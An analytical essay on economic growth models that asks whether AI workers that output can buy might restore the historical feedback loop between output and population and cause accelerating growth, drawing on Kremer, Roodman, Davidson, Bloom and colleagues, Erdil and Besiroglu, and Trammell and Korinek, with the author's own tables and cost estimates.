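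In Robert Allen's account, expanding trade made English wages unusually high, and coal was unusually cheap. Machines that saved labour by burning coal were therefore worth inventing in England, though they would have been unprofitable elsewhere. Trade and manufacturing also spread literacy and numeracy, and organised research eventually became profitable. Joel Mokyr puts more weight on the growth of useful knowledge and the culture that encouraged it. Other historians emphasise energy. Before coal, most energy came from plants, either as firewood or as food for people and animals, so the supply of land limited how much energy each person could use.

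Changes in institutions may also explain growth before 1900. South Korea's economy has at times grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's, and population can't explain the difference. Perhaps bad institutions once held back every country in a similar way. Roodman answers that economists usually count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that more people, in more societies, can try out more kinds of institutions. Garfinkel doubts that institutions accumulate the way inventions do.

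Neither the location nor the timing of the Industrial Revolution refutes the loop. Kremer's equation does not apply separately to countries that share ideas, and Roodman's random shocks allow the takeoff to come centuries earlier or later. However, when Kremer left out the data after 1960, he found signs of a break in 1800, and he thought research productivity might have risen then.

Some economic theories combine the two accounts. In two-sector models, technology improves slowly until an industrial sector that needs little land becomes profitable, and that sector then overtakes farming. Unified growth theory tries to explain both the long stagnation and modern growth with one set of equations. In this theory, population growth can itself cause the shift from stagnation to modern growth. Technology improves faster as population grows, until education becomes worthwhile and families begin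 to behave differently.

The population data also allow a mixture. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fits the periods before and after about 1700 with the same equation:

growth rate = (1/T) · (1 + N/N₀)

Here N is population, and T and N₀ are constants. Growth rises with population in both periods, but T falls from 2,800 years to 593. The growth rate jumps from about 0.09 to 0.39 percent a year at the changeover, when the population is 580 million. Without the jump, the world would have about 800 million people today. Yakovenko attributes the jump to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels.

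### What the accounts imply for AI workers

If the loop drove growth throughout, the substitution step would restart a process that worked for thousands of years. Even then, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that it is unclear whether the number of people or the size of the economy mattered, because the two grew together for most of history. If Yakovenko's mixture is closer to the truth, a larger workforce would still speed up growth, but the pace would also depend on constants that have changed at least once. Figures from before 1700 would be a poor guide to the values of those constants in an economy of AI workers.

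Hanson's model has no population term for AI workers to replace. AI could still start a faster growth mode, but the earlier shifts between modes give no reason to think the new mode's growth rate would depend on the number of workers.

If the phase-transition account is right, the past is least useful as a guide to how AI workers would affect growth. Garfinkel gives a deliberately unfair example in which the hunter-gatherer population of 10,000 BCE suddenly grows to the size of the world population in 2020. If ideas become slightly harder to find as technology advances, Kremer's theory implies that these hunter-gatherers would soon innovate faster than people do today. Anyone who finds this implausible must think that additional minds need schools, energy and suitable institutions before they can have much effect. AI workers would enter an economy that already has these things, so they might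 still accelerate growth. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* similarly argues that the theoretical case for explosive growth would still hold if growth turned out not to have accelerated historically. But the case would then have to rest on how research and production work in modern economies.

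## Why growth stopped accelerating after about 1880

Whether AI workers can take the place of population depends on why the population loop stopped. If it stopped because output no longer produced people, as premise 2 states, AI workers could restart it. They might not help if it stopped for another reason, and the main competing explanation is that returns to research fell. It is hard to decide between the two explanations using the twentieth century, because the number of researchers grew enormously while families were getting smaller.

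### Fewer children as incomes rose

Davidson dates the break to about 1880, when fertility in the richer countries began to fall despite rising incomes. This demographic transition meant that labor was no longer accumulable. Capital and technology still were, but in Davidson's account they don't have increasing returns on their own. Growth therefore settled at a rate where the rising number of researchers offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

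Fertility later fell in the rest of the world too. United Nations figures cited by Roodman show a drop from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20. Following the economist Oded Galor, Roodman attributes this to the growing value of skills. As technology advanced, education paid off more, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. If Galor is right, the loop undermined itself, because the technological progress that had once supported population growth eventually slowed it.

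*1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* (Alexander, 2019) describes this break as the loss of a reliable way to turn money into researchers, since a modern society can only send more of its existing people to college. Industrial machines replaced a great deal of human labor, but they couldn't invent things. Alexander thinks AI could restart the acceleration because it might be able to.

Population growth also has a biological limit. In an accelerating loop, technology eventually improves faster than people can have children, and incomes then rise no matter how many children parents want. Alexander credits Christiano with the idea that England reached this point around 1650. If so, the loop would eventually have run short of people even if fertility had not fallen. This explanation also supports premise 2, because the supply of people is still what fails to keep up.

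The timing fits reasonably well, although it doesn't single out 1880. Davidson found clear acceleration in income data for the United States, England and France in series that start in 1700 or 1800, but very little in series that start in 1900. Alexander puts the end of the acceleration at about 1900 in Britain and 1960 in the world as a whole. This lag is plausible because fertility fell later in poorer countries and their economies could grow quickly by catching up.

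Alexander's main graph is weaker evidence than it looks. It plots the economy's doubling time against years before 2020, and a reader pointed out that counting back from 2050 or 2100 instead brings the recent points much closer to the old trend. Alexander replied with a version by Christiano that uses the size of the economy instead of the date and shows the same break from the trend.

Davidson also asks whether the slowdown could be a random pause like earlier ones. Growth was unusually slow from 200 BCE to 1000 CE, when the economy grew by a factor of 1.7, and from 1200 to 1400, when it did not grow. The world economy then grew 5.4-fold between 1970 and 2020 without accelerating, and the leading economies have grown 10- to 15-fold since about 1900. If acceleration depends on the economy's size, pauses should be measured by how much the economy grew during them, and the recent ones are much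 longer than the earlier ones despite taking fewer years. Something systematic probably changed, but we can't tell from this comparison whether it was the birth rate.

### More research for the same growth

The best-known evidence on returns to research comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They split growth into two parts:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of effective researchers

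For the US economy, they measured growth as the growth rate of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional labor and capital do not explain. To count effective researchers, they divided spending on research and similar investments by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. Research productivity is then the growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers.

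Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, research effort rose by a factor of 23, or about 4.3 percent a year, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Productivity growth therefore fell to a little over half its initial rate (23/41 ≈ 0.56).

The same thing happened in individual technologies, where researchers' goals are easier to see. The density of computer chips has doubled roughly every two years for decades, a pattern called Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues calculate that each doubling now requires more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy reviews this and other studies and describes a similar rise in the research needed for further improvement across varied fields.

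These results are a serious problem for Kremer's simplest model, in which 23 times as many researchers should have made technology grow 23 times as fast. The number of researchers may have risen less than measured, if formal research replaced tinkering that nobody had counted. But the simple model would fit the results only if this explained nearly all of the measured increase.

However, the results don't show that returns to research fell around 1880. The economy-wide series starts in the 1930s, half a century later. More importantly, falling research productivity is different from falling returns. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity falls by 3.1 percent for every 1 percent improvement in technology, so doubling technology makes the next 1 percent improvement about 8.6 times as hard (2^3.1). The same relationship could have held in 1700. If so, ideas were getting harder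 to find throughout the period when growth was accelerating, and the fall in research productivity would not explain why the acceleration stopped. To explain that, research productivity would have to have started falling by more for each 1 percent improvement in technology.

### The semi-endogenous explanation of steady growth

Semi-endogenous growth theory offers an explanation for why growth stopped accelerating. In this theory, each improvement in technology makes the next one harder, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Lasting growth in income per person therefore requires a growing number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues estimate that, to keep technology growing at a constant rate, the number of researchers has to grow 3.1 times as fast as technology. Research effort that grows by 4.3 percent a year can therefore sustain technological growth of about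 1.4 percent a year (4.3/3.1). Steady growth requires a roughly exponential rise in researchers, and acceleration would require the growth rate of research effort itself to keep rising.

The population loop could have accelerated growth while it operated, so on this view steady growth in the twentieth century doesn't refute it.

Roodman points out a difficulty with this explanation. US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7 percent a year. If population growth were the ultimate source of growth in income per person, we would expect income growth to have slowed too.

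The usual reply is that research effort can grow faster than population for a long time. The leading countries moved a larger share of their workers and spending into research, and more countries, such as Japan, reached the technological frontier. Other one-off changes helped. Davidson cites an estimate that much of US growth over about half a century may have come from better use of talent, as women and Black Americans entered professions that had largely excluded them.

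I find this reply plausible, but it has two problems. It makes steady income growth something of a coincidence, since a rising research share had to offset falling population growth for about two centuries. It also weakens the simple explanation that growth stopped accelerating because researchers were scarce. Research effort grew about twice as fast as world population did when population growth peaked in the 1960s. Davidson acknowledges that the rising share of spending on research makes the lack of acceleration more surprising for models in which that share is constant.

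If nothing else changed and research effort grew only as fast as the US population did in the 2010s, technology would eventually grow by about 0.2 percent a year (0.7/3.1). Davidson therefore thinks stagnation is plausible without advanced AI, and puts the probability that semi-endogenous models are the right explanation for the recent period at about 75 percent.

### A model with four inputs

Roodman's many-input model makes it possible to compare the two explanations directly. Output Y depends on technology A, capital K, population P and skills H:

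Y = A · K^0.3 · P^0.3 · H^0.3

The exponents show how much each input matters. A 1 percent increase in capital raises output by 0.3 percent, for example, and a 1 percent increase in technology raises it by 1 percent. Natural resources have the remaining weight of 0.1 and stay fixed. Society invests a constant share of output in each of the four inputs. For technology, leaving out depreciation,

increase in A per year = s · A^φ_A · Y

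The exponent φ_A (phi) measures how existing technology affects further research. If it is negative, each advance makes a unit of research spending less productive. Returns to research, in the sense used earlier, are 1/(1 − φ_A).

If something permanently raises output by 1 percent, investment also rises, and each input that responds to output gradually increases. Capital ends up 1 percent higher, which adds 0.3 percent to output. Technology ends up 1/(1 − φ_A) percent higher and adds the same percentage to output. If the additions from all these inputs total more than 1 percent, the first increase in output has caused a larger second one, and growth accelerates. If they total less, the effect fades, and lasting growth requires an input that grows independently of output.

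In general, growth accelerates if

Σ αᵢ · (1 + φᵢ/(1 − φ_A)) > 1

where αᵢ is the weight of input i, φᵢ is the effect of technology on investment in that input, and the sum covers only inputs that respond to output. Roodman sets φ at −0.1 for population and 0.1 for skills, to reflect Galor's argument that better technology leads parents to have fewer but better-educated children. If population stops responding to output altogether, its term drops out of the sum.

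The table applies this condition to three values of φ_A. The results are the author's own calculations from Roodman's conditions and illustrative parameters.

| Contribution to the sum | φ_A = −3 | φ_A = −0.5 | φ_A = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Skills | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Technology | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Population | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| **Total, population responsive** | **1.15** | **1.57** | **2.15** |
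| **Total, population not responsive** | **0.86** | **1.29** | **1.89** |

Roodman estimated the first value, −3, from US data for 1930–2015, using a modified version of Bloom and colleagues' method. Their own figure corresponds to −2.1. Roodman's is lower because he adjusts research spending for consumer prices instead of skilled wages, since research in this model uses general output. He uses the second value, −0.5, for illustration, basing it on a simulation by Jones of growth since 25,000 BCE. He gets the third, 0.2, by converting the scale exponent of 0.55 from the historical fit.

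With the weak returns in the first column, growth accelerates if more output brings more people and settles down if it doesn't. This holds for any φ_A between −9 and about −1.6, a range that includes both estimates from modern data. With φ_A at −0.5, growth accelerates either way, so the demographic transition could not have stopped the acceleration.

That second result depends on the model's assumption that output can raise skills without limit, but people can spend only so many years in education. If skills don't respond to output either, the total for φ_A = −0.5 falls from 1.29 to 0.97, just below the threshold.

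The third column is harder to reconcile with Davidson's account. If returns before 1880 were as high as the historical fit implies, losing the population link would have left the total at 1.89, and growth would have kept accelerating. A fall in returns from 0.2 to −3 would not have been enough alone either, because the total would still have been 1.15. In this model, acceleration ends only if both changes occur. However, the figure of 0.2 is not firm evidence that returns fell, because it relies on assumed weights and the historical data are compatible with a wide range of returns.

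Davidson argues that the demographic transition would have ended the acceleration even if returns had diminished much less steeply. This is true in models where more research requires more researchers, because technology then stops responding to output once population does. Only capital and skills remain in the sum, and they total 0.6. In Roodman's model, output can buy research directly. Reality is somewhere in between, since laboratories need equipment as well as staff, and a richer society can move people into research from other jobs.

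Roodman's point about US population provides another check on the first column. If population grows at a rate set outside the model and φ_A is −3, output eventually grows 2.1 times as fast as population. Income per person would then grow by 3.2 percent a year at the population growth rate of the 1820s and by 0.8 percent at the 2010s rate. Actual growth was about 1.7 percent throughout. The economy may take a long time to reach these rates, and the rising share of research would have helped sustain growth, but the model doesn't by itself explain why growth stayed steady.

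Even with a total above 1, growth may still accelerate slowly. Ignoring depreciation, a fully responsive economy with total T eventually has a scale exponent of about 1 − 1/T, which is only 0.13 for the total of 1.15. The economy would then have to double about 25 times for its growth rate to rise tenfold, compared with nine times for a total of 1.57 and about six times with Roodman's historical exponent of 0.55. So even if losing the population link did end the acceleration, restoring that link with modern returns to research would not necessarily bring back the historical pace.

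### Which explanations leave room for AI

If growth stopped accelerating because higher output no longer led to more people, AI workers could restart the acceleration, provided that they can do what people did in the feedback loop between output and population. This holds whether population growth was limited by parents' choices or by the biological maximum on births. AI might also restart the acceleration under semi-endogenous theory, although that theory explains modern growth by diminishing returns as well as by population. If output could buy AI researchers, research effort could grow at a rising rate, which might outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

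If returns to research fell, whether growth could accelerate again depends on how far they fell. In Roodman's model, a fall to −3 would still allow slow acceleration once labor responds to output again. A fall below −9 would rule it out, but neither modern estimate is close to that. Davidson adds that returns could recover, since technology may have easy and difficult stretches, and that returns may already be higher in some fields, such as AI software. In that case growth could accelerate again, but the timing would depend on what remains to be discovered and would be hard to predict from history.

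Another possibility is that the entry of new firms keeps growth steady. Davidson discusses a model by the economist Pietro Peretto in which research has increasing returns, but new firms spread research effort more thinly. Growth then stays constant without any change in population or in the difficulty of finding ideas. More AI workers might just end up spread across more firms. Davidson doubts the model because it implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the population, whereas many markets have become more concentrated. The model also implies that output would become infinite in finite time if a government banned new firms.

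If the phase-transition account of the industrial revolution is right, the steady growth that followed needs no special explanation. AI workers would then have no broken link to repair, and any acceleration they caused would be a new development.

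## Replacing population with AI workers in the growth equations

Models of the population loop need equations for output, technology and the number of people. The substitution step keeps the equations for output and technology, and replaces the one for people. In Kremer's simple model, population rises until income per person is back at subsistence. In the AI version, labor has two parts:

total labor = human labor + AI labor

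The number of people now comes from outside the model. The number of AI workers depends on output, because people can spend part of it on chips, electricity and robots:

yearly increase in AI workers = (spending on AI workers ÷ cost of one AI worker) − AI workers that wear out

Total labor then takes the place of population in the equations for output and technology.

Davidson illustrates this version with a deliberately extreme scenario, in which Google announces tomorrow that it has built robots that can do any human laborer's tasks for less money. Building more robots would turn output into labor, so labor would be accumulable, as it was before the demographic transition. Growth was superexponential then, and Davidson argues that we should expect the same again by default. The argument compares three periods:

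| Period | Feedback loop | Does output increase total labor? | Growth of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1880 | Ideas raise output, which supports more people, who have more ideas | Yes | Accelerating |
| 1880 to the present | Ideas raise output, which makes people richer | No | Roughly constant |
| With AI workers | Ideas raise output, which buys more AI workers, which produce more ideas | Yes | Accelerating (predicted) |

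The growth patterns before and after 1880 come from historical data, while the pattern for AI workers is a prediction by analogy. After considering many objections, Davidson gives the robot scenario a more than one-in-three chance of leading to explosive growth.

A small stock of AI workers would add little to the growth of total labor at first, however fast it grew. Suppose human labor grows by 1 percent a year and AI labor by 50 percent. When AI workers do 1 percent of the work, total labor grows by only 1.5 percent a year. When they do half of it, total labor grows by 25.5 percent. At these invented rates, their share of the work would take nearly 12 years to rise from 1 percent to half.

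### A machine that copies people

The argument so far doesn't depend on anything special about AI. *The Duplicator*, by Karnofsky, shows this with a machine borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. A person walks in and two identical adults walk out, both with that person's skills and memories. The machine can make any number of copies, each at a noticeable cost. Since the copies are people, they can have ideas and do any job a person can do, so the machine changes only how the economy gets more workers.

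Karnofsky gives an example with 100 people who produce 100 units of output in the first year. Every 10 units of output allow one more copy, and 100 people have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5 percent a year. The table continues the example for ten years, with and without each half of the loop. The results are the author's own arithmetic.

| | Output in year 1 | Output in year 10 | Growth into year 2 | Growth into year 10 |
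|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, but no new ideas | 100 | 236 | 10% | 10% |
| New ideas, but no copying | 100 | 155 | 5% | 5% |
| Both | 100 | 607 | 15.5% | 33% |

Growth accelerates when more workers produce more ideas and the resulting rise in output per worker pays for more AI workers. Either effect alone gives constant growth.

AI workers would restore the old feedback loop, in which more output supports more workers, and would also remove the biological limit on population growth. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this limit also holds economic growth to a similar order of magnitude, which would fit the fact that much faster growth has not been sustained in the past.

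Some of the benefits Karnofsky describes come from choosing whom to copy. Many copies of Jennifer Doudna, the biologist who co-invented the gene-editing method CRISPR, could work on experiments that she has no time for. This would raise the average ability of the workforce as well as its size, but the growth equations include only the effect of size.

Karnofsky also suggests that the machine might bring back the historical pace of acceleration, which, by Roodman's fit, would take the economy to infinite size sometime in the next century. The thought experiment doesn't support this timing, because the historical pace depended on how quickly more output led to more people, and the machine changes that relationship. The numerical example also assumes that ideas never become harder to find, so it can't show whether growth would accelerate under realistic returns to research.

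### The condition for accelerating growth

Erdil and Besiroglu derive a condition that takes this difficulty into account. Let K be the combined stock of everything people can accumulate except technology, including machines, buildings and AI workers. Then

Y = A · K^β

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) · I^λ

where Y is output, A is technology and I is spending on research. The exponent β (beta) measures the returns to accumulable inputs in production. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. λ (lambda) and φ (phi) do the same jobs as ψ and θ in the general version of Kremer's research equation, so the returns to research are λ/φ. (This φ is different from φ_A in Roodman's model.)

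Assume that people invest constant shares of output in K and in research, and that there is no depreciation. Now suppose output could grow forever at a constant rate g.

1. Investment in K would grow at rate g, so K would eventually grow at rate g too.
2. Research spending would also grow at rate g. Technology can grow at a constant rate only if A^(−φ) · I^λ stays constant, which requires A to grow at (λ/φ) · g.
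3. Output grows at the growth rate of A plus β times the growth rate of K, which comes to (λ/φ + β) · g.

This matches the assumed rate g only if λ/φ + β = 1. If the sum is greater than 1, output grows faster than assumed, which speeds up investment and research, so growth accelerates. The condition is therefore

λ/φ + β > 1

If λ/φ is about 0.32, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, β has to exceed 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this condition easy to meet. The argument about the second computer factory implies that β should be 1 if people can accumulate every physical input.

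The condition depends on technology multiplying the output of everything else. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a harsher case, in which output can grow only if technology and the other inputs rise in fixed proportions. The returns to research would then have to exceed one half, so 0.32 would not be enough.

The same algebra gives the scale exponent for an economy of AI workers:

B = (λ/φ + β − 1) / (1/φ + β)

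With β = 1, λ = 1 and φ = 3.1, B is about 0.24. The economy would have to double about 14 times for its growth rate to rise tenfold, compared with six times under Roodman's historical exponent of 0.55. Halving both λ and φ would leave their ratio unchanged but lower B to about 0.20, and the tenfold rise would then take 17 doublings. These figures are the author's own calculations. They describe how the growth rate changes as the economy expands, but not what it is at the start.

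### The same condition in Kremer's model

In Kremer's model, people are the input that accumulates and land is fixed, so people's share in production, α, corresponds to β. Growth accelerates if the returns to research, ψ/θ, exceed land's share, 1 − α. This condition rearranges to ψ/θ + α > 1, which is the same inequality with α in place of β.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, derive an equivalent condition for a fully automated economy. They note that Kremer's model is the same with labor in place of capital. Growth accelerates under the same condition in both models, but at different speeds, because population in Kremer's model adjusts instantly, while machines and AI workers accumulate over time.

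The next table uses the inequality to compare the Malthusian economy with an AI economy. Each entry is λ/φ + β. The comparison is the author's own.

| Economy | β | λ/φ = 0.32 | λ/φ = 0.6 | λ/φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and land | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 2.67 |
| People, capital and land | 0.90 | 1.22 | 1.50 | 2.90 |
| AI workers and capital | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.60 | 3.00 |

With modern returns to research, Kremer's economy falls just short of the threshold for acceleration, while the AI economy is well above it. The old loop could still have accelerated growth, since the gap of 0.01 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Kremer calls a land share of one third generous, and his calibration implies returns to research of 2. Trammell and Korinek also cite an estimate of about 0.6 by Ekerdt and Wu, who allow for the fall in researchers' average ability as a larger share of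 the population has gone into research.

Most of the difference between 0.99 and 1.32 doesn't come from AI either. Kremer's simple model has no capital, and with capital included and a land share of 0.1, the sum is 1.22. Replacing people with AI workers adds only the last 0.10, and that assumes no fixed input matters any more. If natural resources keep a share of 5 percent, slightly above their current share according to Trammell and Korinek, the sum for the AI economy is 1.27.

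So an AI economy would meet the condition for much the same reason that a population of people and machines would have met it, if output had kept increasing the number of people. This supports the analogy between AI workers and population. But the result depends on a modern estimate of research returns and an argument about returns to scale, so errors in the ancient population figures would not change it.

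### Which parameters come from history

The following inventory is for Erdil and Besiroglu's models, with Kremer's and Roodman's for comparison.

| Quantity | Historical models | AI version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the output and research equations | Technology multiplies the output of other inputs, and more research effort improves it | The same | Carries over |
| Scale exponent, B | About 1 (Kremer) or 0.55 (Roodman) | About 0.24, calculated from λ, φ and β | Does not carry over |
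| General pace of growth, s | Fitted to past growth | Depends on the cost and productivity of AI workers | Does not carry over |
| Returns to research, λ/φ | The fit allows any value above land's share | About 0.32 | Re-estimated |
| λ and φ separately | The fit gives only one combination of the two | Modern estimates give only their ratio | Assumed |
| Share of fixed inputs | One third, or 0.1 with capital | Zero to 5 percent | Re-estimated |
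| Labor's share in production | About two thirds | 0.7 | Re-estimated |
| Saving rate | Not in Kremer's simple model | About 20 percent | Modern data |
| Ideas per worker | Part of the fitted pace | The same as for a person | New assumption |
| Price of a worker | Subsistence income | Cost of chips and electricity | New |
| Lifespan of a worker | Not modeled separately | A few years of hardware use | New |
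| Share of investment spent on workers | Not in Kremer's simple model | 70 percent | New |
| Substitution between AI and human labor | Not needed | Perfect | New assumption |

The historical fits supply the form of the equations but none of the numbers. The most important number for whether growth accelerates, λ/φ, comes from US data since the 1930s, and even that estimate may not apply. Researchers usually measure returns to research in an economy that is growing steadily, and an economy filling up with AI workers would be very far from steady growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists measuring these returns away from steady growth as work still to be done.

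The price, lifespan and investment share of AI workers don't appear in λ/φ + β, but they affect how fast the economy grows at first, and therefore whether accelerating growth passes 30 percent in a few years or much later. In a second model, Erdil and Besiroglu leave out technological progress and assume constant returns, so growth settles at a constant rate instead of accelerating indefinitely. They find that growth can still be explosive if AI workers are cheap enough.

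In that second model, growth is fastest when 70 percent of investment goes to AI workers and 30 percent to other capital, matching their shares in production, though investors may not choose this split. The saving rate needed for explosive growth depends heavily on how long hardware lasts. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that depreciation of around 30 percent a year would raise the required rate from about 20 to 40 percent, a level some East Asian countries have reached. They assume much lower depreciation, but their cost estimate is for a chip that runs for three years, which suggests losing about a third of the stock annually.

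### The knife-edge objection

Growth models like these have a reputation for being sensitive to small changes in their assumptions. In the simplest one, technology is fixed and output is proportional to K^β. If β is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant. If β is slightly lower, the growth rate falls toward zero, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite in a finite time. A critic could reasonably suspect that the forecast of explosive growth just reflects a convenient choice of exponent.

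However, only constant growth requires an exact value, with λ/φ + β equal to 1. Growth accelerates whenever the sum is above 1, so if returns to research are 0.32, any β from 0.69 to 1 is enough. Davidson writes that economists spent decades looking for theories in which long-run growth is reliably exponential, and found this surprisingly hard. Growiec proved that a wide class of models can produce constant growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value. Semi-endogenous theory avoids this by relying on population to grow at a constant rate, but the United Nations projects that population growth will slow. This made Davidson more inclined to see the steady growth since 1900 as temporary.

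A sum slightly above or below 1 also changes the growth rate only slowly. If λ is 1 and the sum is 1.01, the economy has to double more than 300 times before its growth rate rises tenfold. If the sum is 0.99, the growth rate takes about 100 doublings to fall by half. The two economies would eventually be completely different, but their forecasts for this century would be indistinguishable.

Trammell and Korinek give another example of fast growth without acceleration. Suppose technology improves by 1 percent a year regardless of research spending, and natural resources are fixed and have a 5 percent share of production. If people can accumulate all the other inputs, growth settles at 20 percent a year (0.01/0.05). If they can accumulate only capital, with a share of a third, growth settles at 1.5 percent. The fixed resources prevent acceleration in the first case, but growth is still more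 than ten times as fast as in the second.

Accelerating growth also doesn't have to lead to infinite output. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of size instead of a power of it. Each doubling of the growth rate then requires twice as many doublings of size as the one before. Growth speeds up forever and size overtakes any exponential, but it remains finite at every date. Roodman's model reaches infinity because its growth rate depends on a power of y.

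The objection is more convincing as a doubt about whether the parameters would stay constant. The condition uses a single value each for λ/φ and β, for an economy that may become thousands of times larger. If returns to research fell to 0.1, β would have to exceed 0.9. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that returns could fall as research advances, and that today's estimates of returns to scale may not apply in an economy short of some other input. The inequality leaves some room for error, but it doesn't rule out changes of that size.

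### When AI workers replace people only in part

Adding human and AI labor together assumes perfect substitution, meaning that one AI worker always replaces the same amount of human labor, in every job and however few people still work. This is a strong assumption, because an AI system might do most of a nurse's or an engineer's work and still need a person for the rest, and that person's labor would become more valuable as the number of AI systems grew.

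The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is infinite for perfect substitutes, and when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. The next table shows how total labor changes as AI labor increases and human labor stays the same. AI labor, human labor and total labor all start at one unit, and the two kinds of labor have equal weight. The author calculated the figures using the standard formula for a constant elasticity.

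| Elasticity between human and AI labor | Total labor with 100 times as much AI labor | With 10,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitution) | 50.5 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

If the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labor is 2, human workers still make some difference, but total labor eventually rises almost in proportion to AI labor. The substitution step therefore doesn't require AI workers to be perfect substitutes. Davidson notes that in many models the elasticity between capital and labor only has to rise above 1, so that enough capital, perhaps a very large amount, can fully replace any worker. If the elasticity between human and AI labor is 0.5, total labor never exceeds twice its starting value. Growth then depends on which tasks still need people and whether AI can eventually do them.

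Existing estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are unfavorable to the assumption that AI workers can replace people. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States, and Trammell and Korinek, in a 2025 revision of their paper, found no sign in economic data that the elasticity had risen above 1. But these estimates describe machines that people have to operate. Davidson gives the example of handing out more laptops, which stops being useful when nobody is left to use them. AI that could also do the user's job would change the elasticity itself. Past estimates therefore don't refute the assumption, but they do show that it departs greatly from how capital has worked so far.

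An elasticity of 1 is a useful middle case, because AI workers then have a fixed share of labor's contribution and the condition for acceleration still applies. If capital has a share of 0.3 and labor 0.7, and AI workers provide a fraction x of labor's contribution, then β = 0.3 + 0.7x. If output can buy all the inputs to research, growth accelerates when x is above about 54 percent. If research also depends on people to the same extent as production, its returns shrink to 0.32x, and the threshold rises to about 69 percent. These thresholds are again the author's own calculations.

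The result also depends on which kinds of work AI can do. If AI could fully automate research but production still needed human labor, β would be only 0.3 and the sum would be 0.62. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that, under Bloom and colleagues' estimate, automating research alone could cause a temporary burst of explosive growth but would not sustain it. Automating production has a more reliable effect in their models. If machines could do all production work and technology kept improving at a constant rate, the growth rate would increase at that same rate. With technology improving by 1 percent a year, and ignoring depreciation, growth would take about 230 years to rise from 3 to 30 percent, unless AI workers were cheap enough for growth to start well above 3 percent.

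## Whether output can buy AI workers as it once supported people

In the population loop, new workers needed food and about two decades to grow up, but their numbers did not depend on investors. Companies can add AI workers much faster if they can get chips, buildings and electricity. But the hardware lasts only a few years, and companies build it only if they expect it to earn a return.

Unlike the new people in past population growth, AI workers are not consumers, so the extra output would have to go to existing people or into further investment. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could make explosive growth harder, especially if AI does little to speed up research. But they argue that raising everyone in a country to the living standards of its wealthiest residents would multiply output many times, and would need no new technology if resources were plentiful.

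### How cheap an AI worker has to be

The second model by Erdil and Besiroglu, which leaves out technological progress, gives a price at which the growing number of AI workers is enough for 30 percent growth:

cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here s is the saving rate, the share of output that people invest. The exponent comes from labor's weight of 0.7 in production. If people save half as much, an AI worker has to cost about 2.7 times less for growth to stay the same. At $15,000 per worker, the required saving rate is about 20 percent, which is normal for Western countries. At $60,000 it is about 53 percent, and at $150,000 people would have to invest everything they produce.

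AI workers could be cheap enough for employers and still too expensive for explosive growth. The average American wage is $33.54 an hour, according to figures in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), or about $70,000 for a full-time year. An AI worker that cost $60,000 once and lasted several years would cost an employer far less. But for output to grow by 30 percent a year when people save and invest 20 percent of it, each dollar invested has to add $1.50 of output a year (0.3/0.2). The $60,000 AI worker would have to add $90,000 a year, and a $15,000 one would have to add $22,500.

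The $15,000 estimate assumes that AI software can match the efficiency of the human brain, which by one estimate performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations per second. Erdil and Besiroglu divide the number of calculations the brain performs in a year by the number a dollar buys over the three-year life of an Nvidia H100 chip. This gives the cost of a year's work, but the formula needs the price of a worker who stays in service. With the same inputs, that worker would cost $37,500, which covers about five eighths of an H100 and three years of energy.

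Two other assumptions are too pessimistic. The estimate includes $30,000 of energy per chip. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a baseline of 14 cents per kilowatt-hour for a gas-powered site with 500,000 chips. At that price, a 700-watt chip would use about $2,600 of electricity in three years. The estimate also leaves out that a chip can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. Correcting both assumptions lowers the price to about $5,000 per employee replaced and the required saving rate to 9 percent.

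Uncertainty about the brain's computing speed matters more than any of these corrections. If the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, every price above is ten times higher. In that case, Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth unlikely at current hardware prices. Physical work also needs robots. They cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot. At that price, robots alone would require a saving rate of 75 percent if each replaced one person, or 27 percent if each worked around the clock.

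### What AI work costs in 2026

Measured running costs do not depend on a comparison with the brain. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations. The most productive model, GLM 5.2, cost $1.92 per task and saved an expert an average of 1.64 hours, counting failed attempts as saving nothing. That is about $1.17 per hour saved, or $2,300 for a 2,000-hour working year. Electricity was a tiny part of the cost, since each task used about 0.12 kilowatt-hours.

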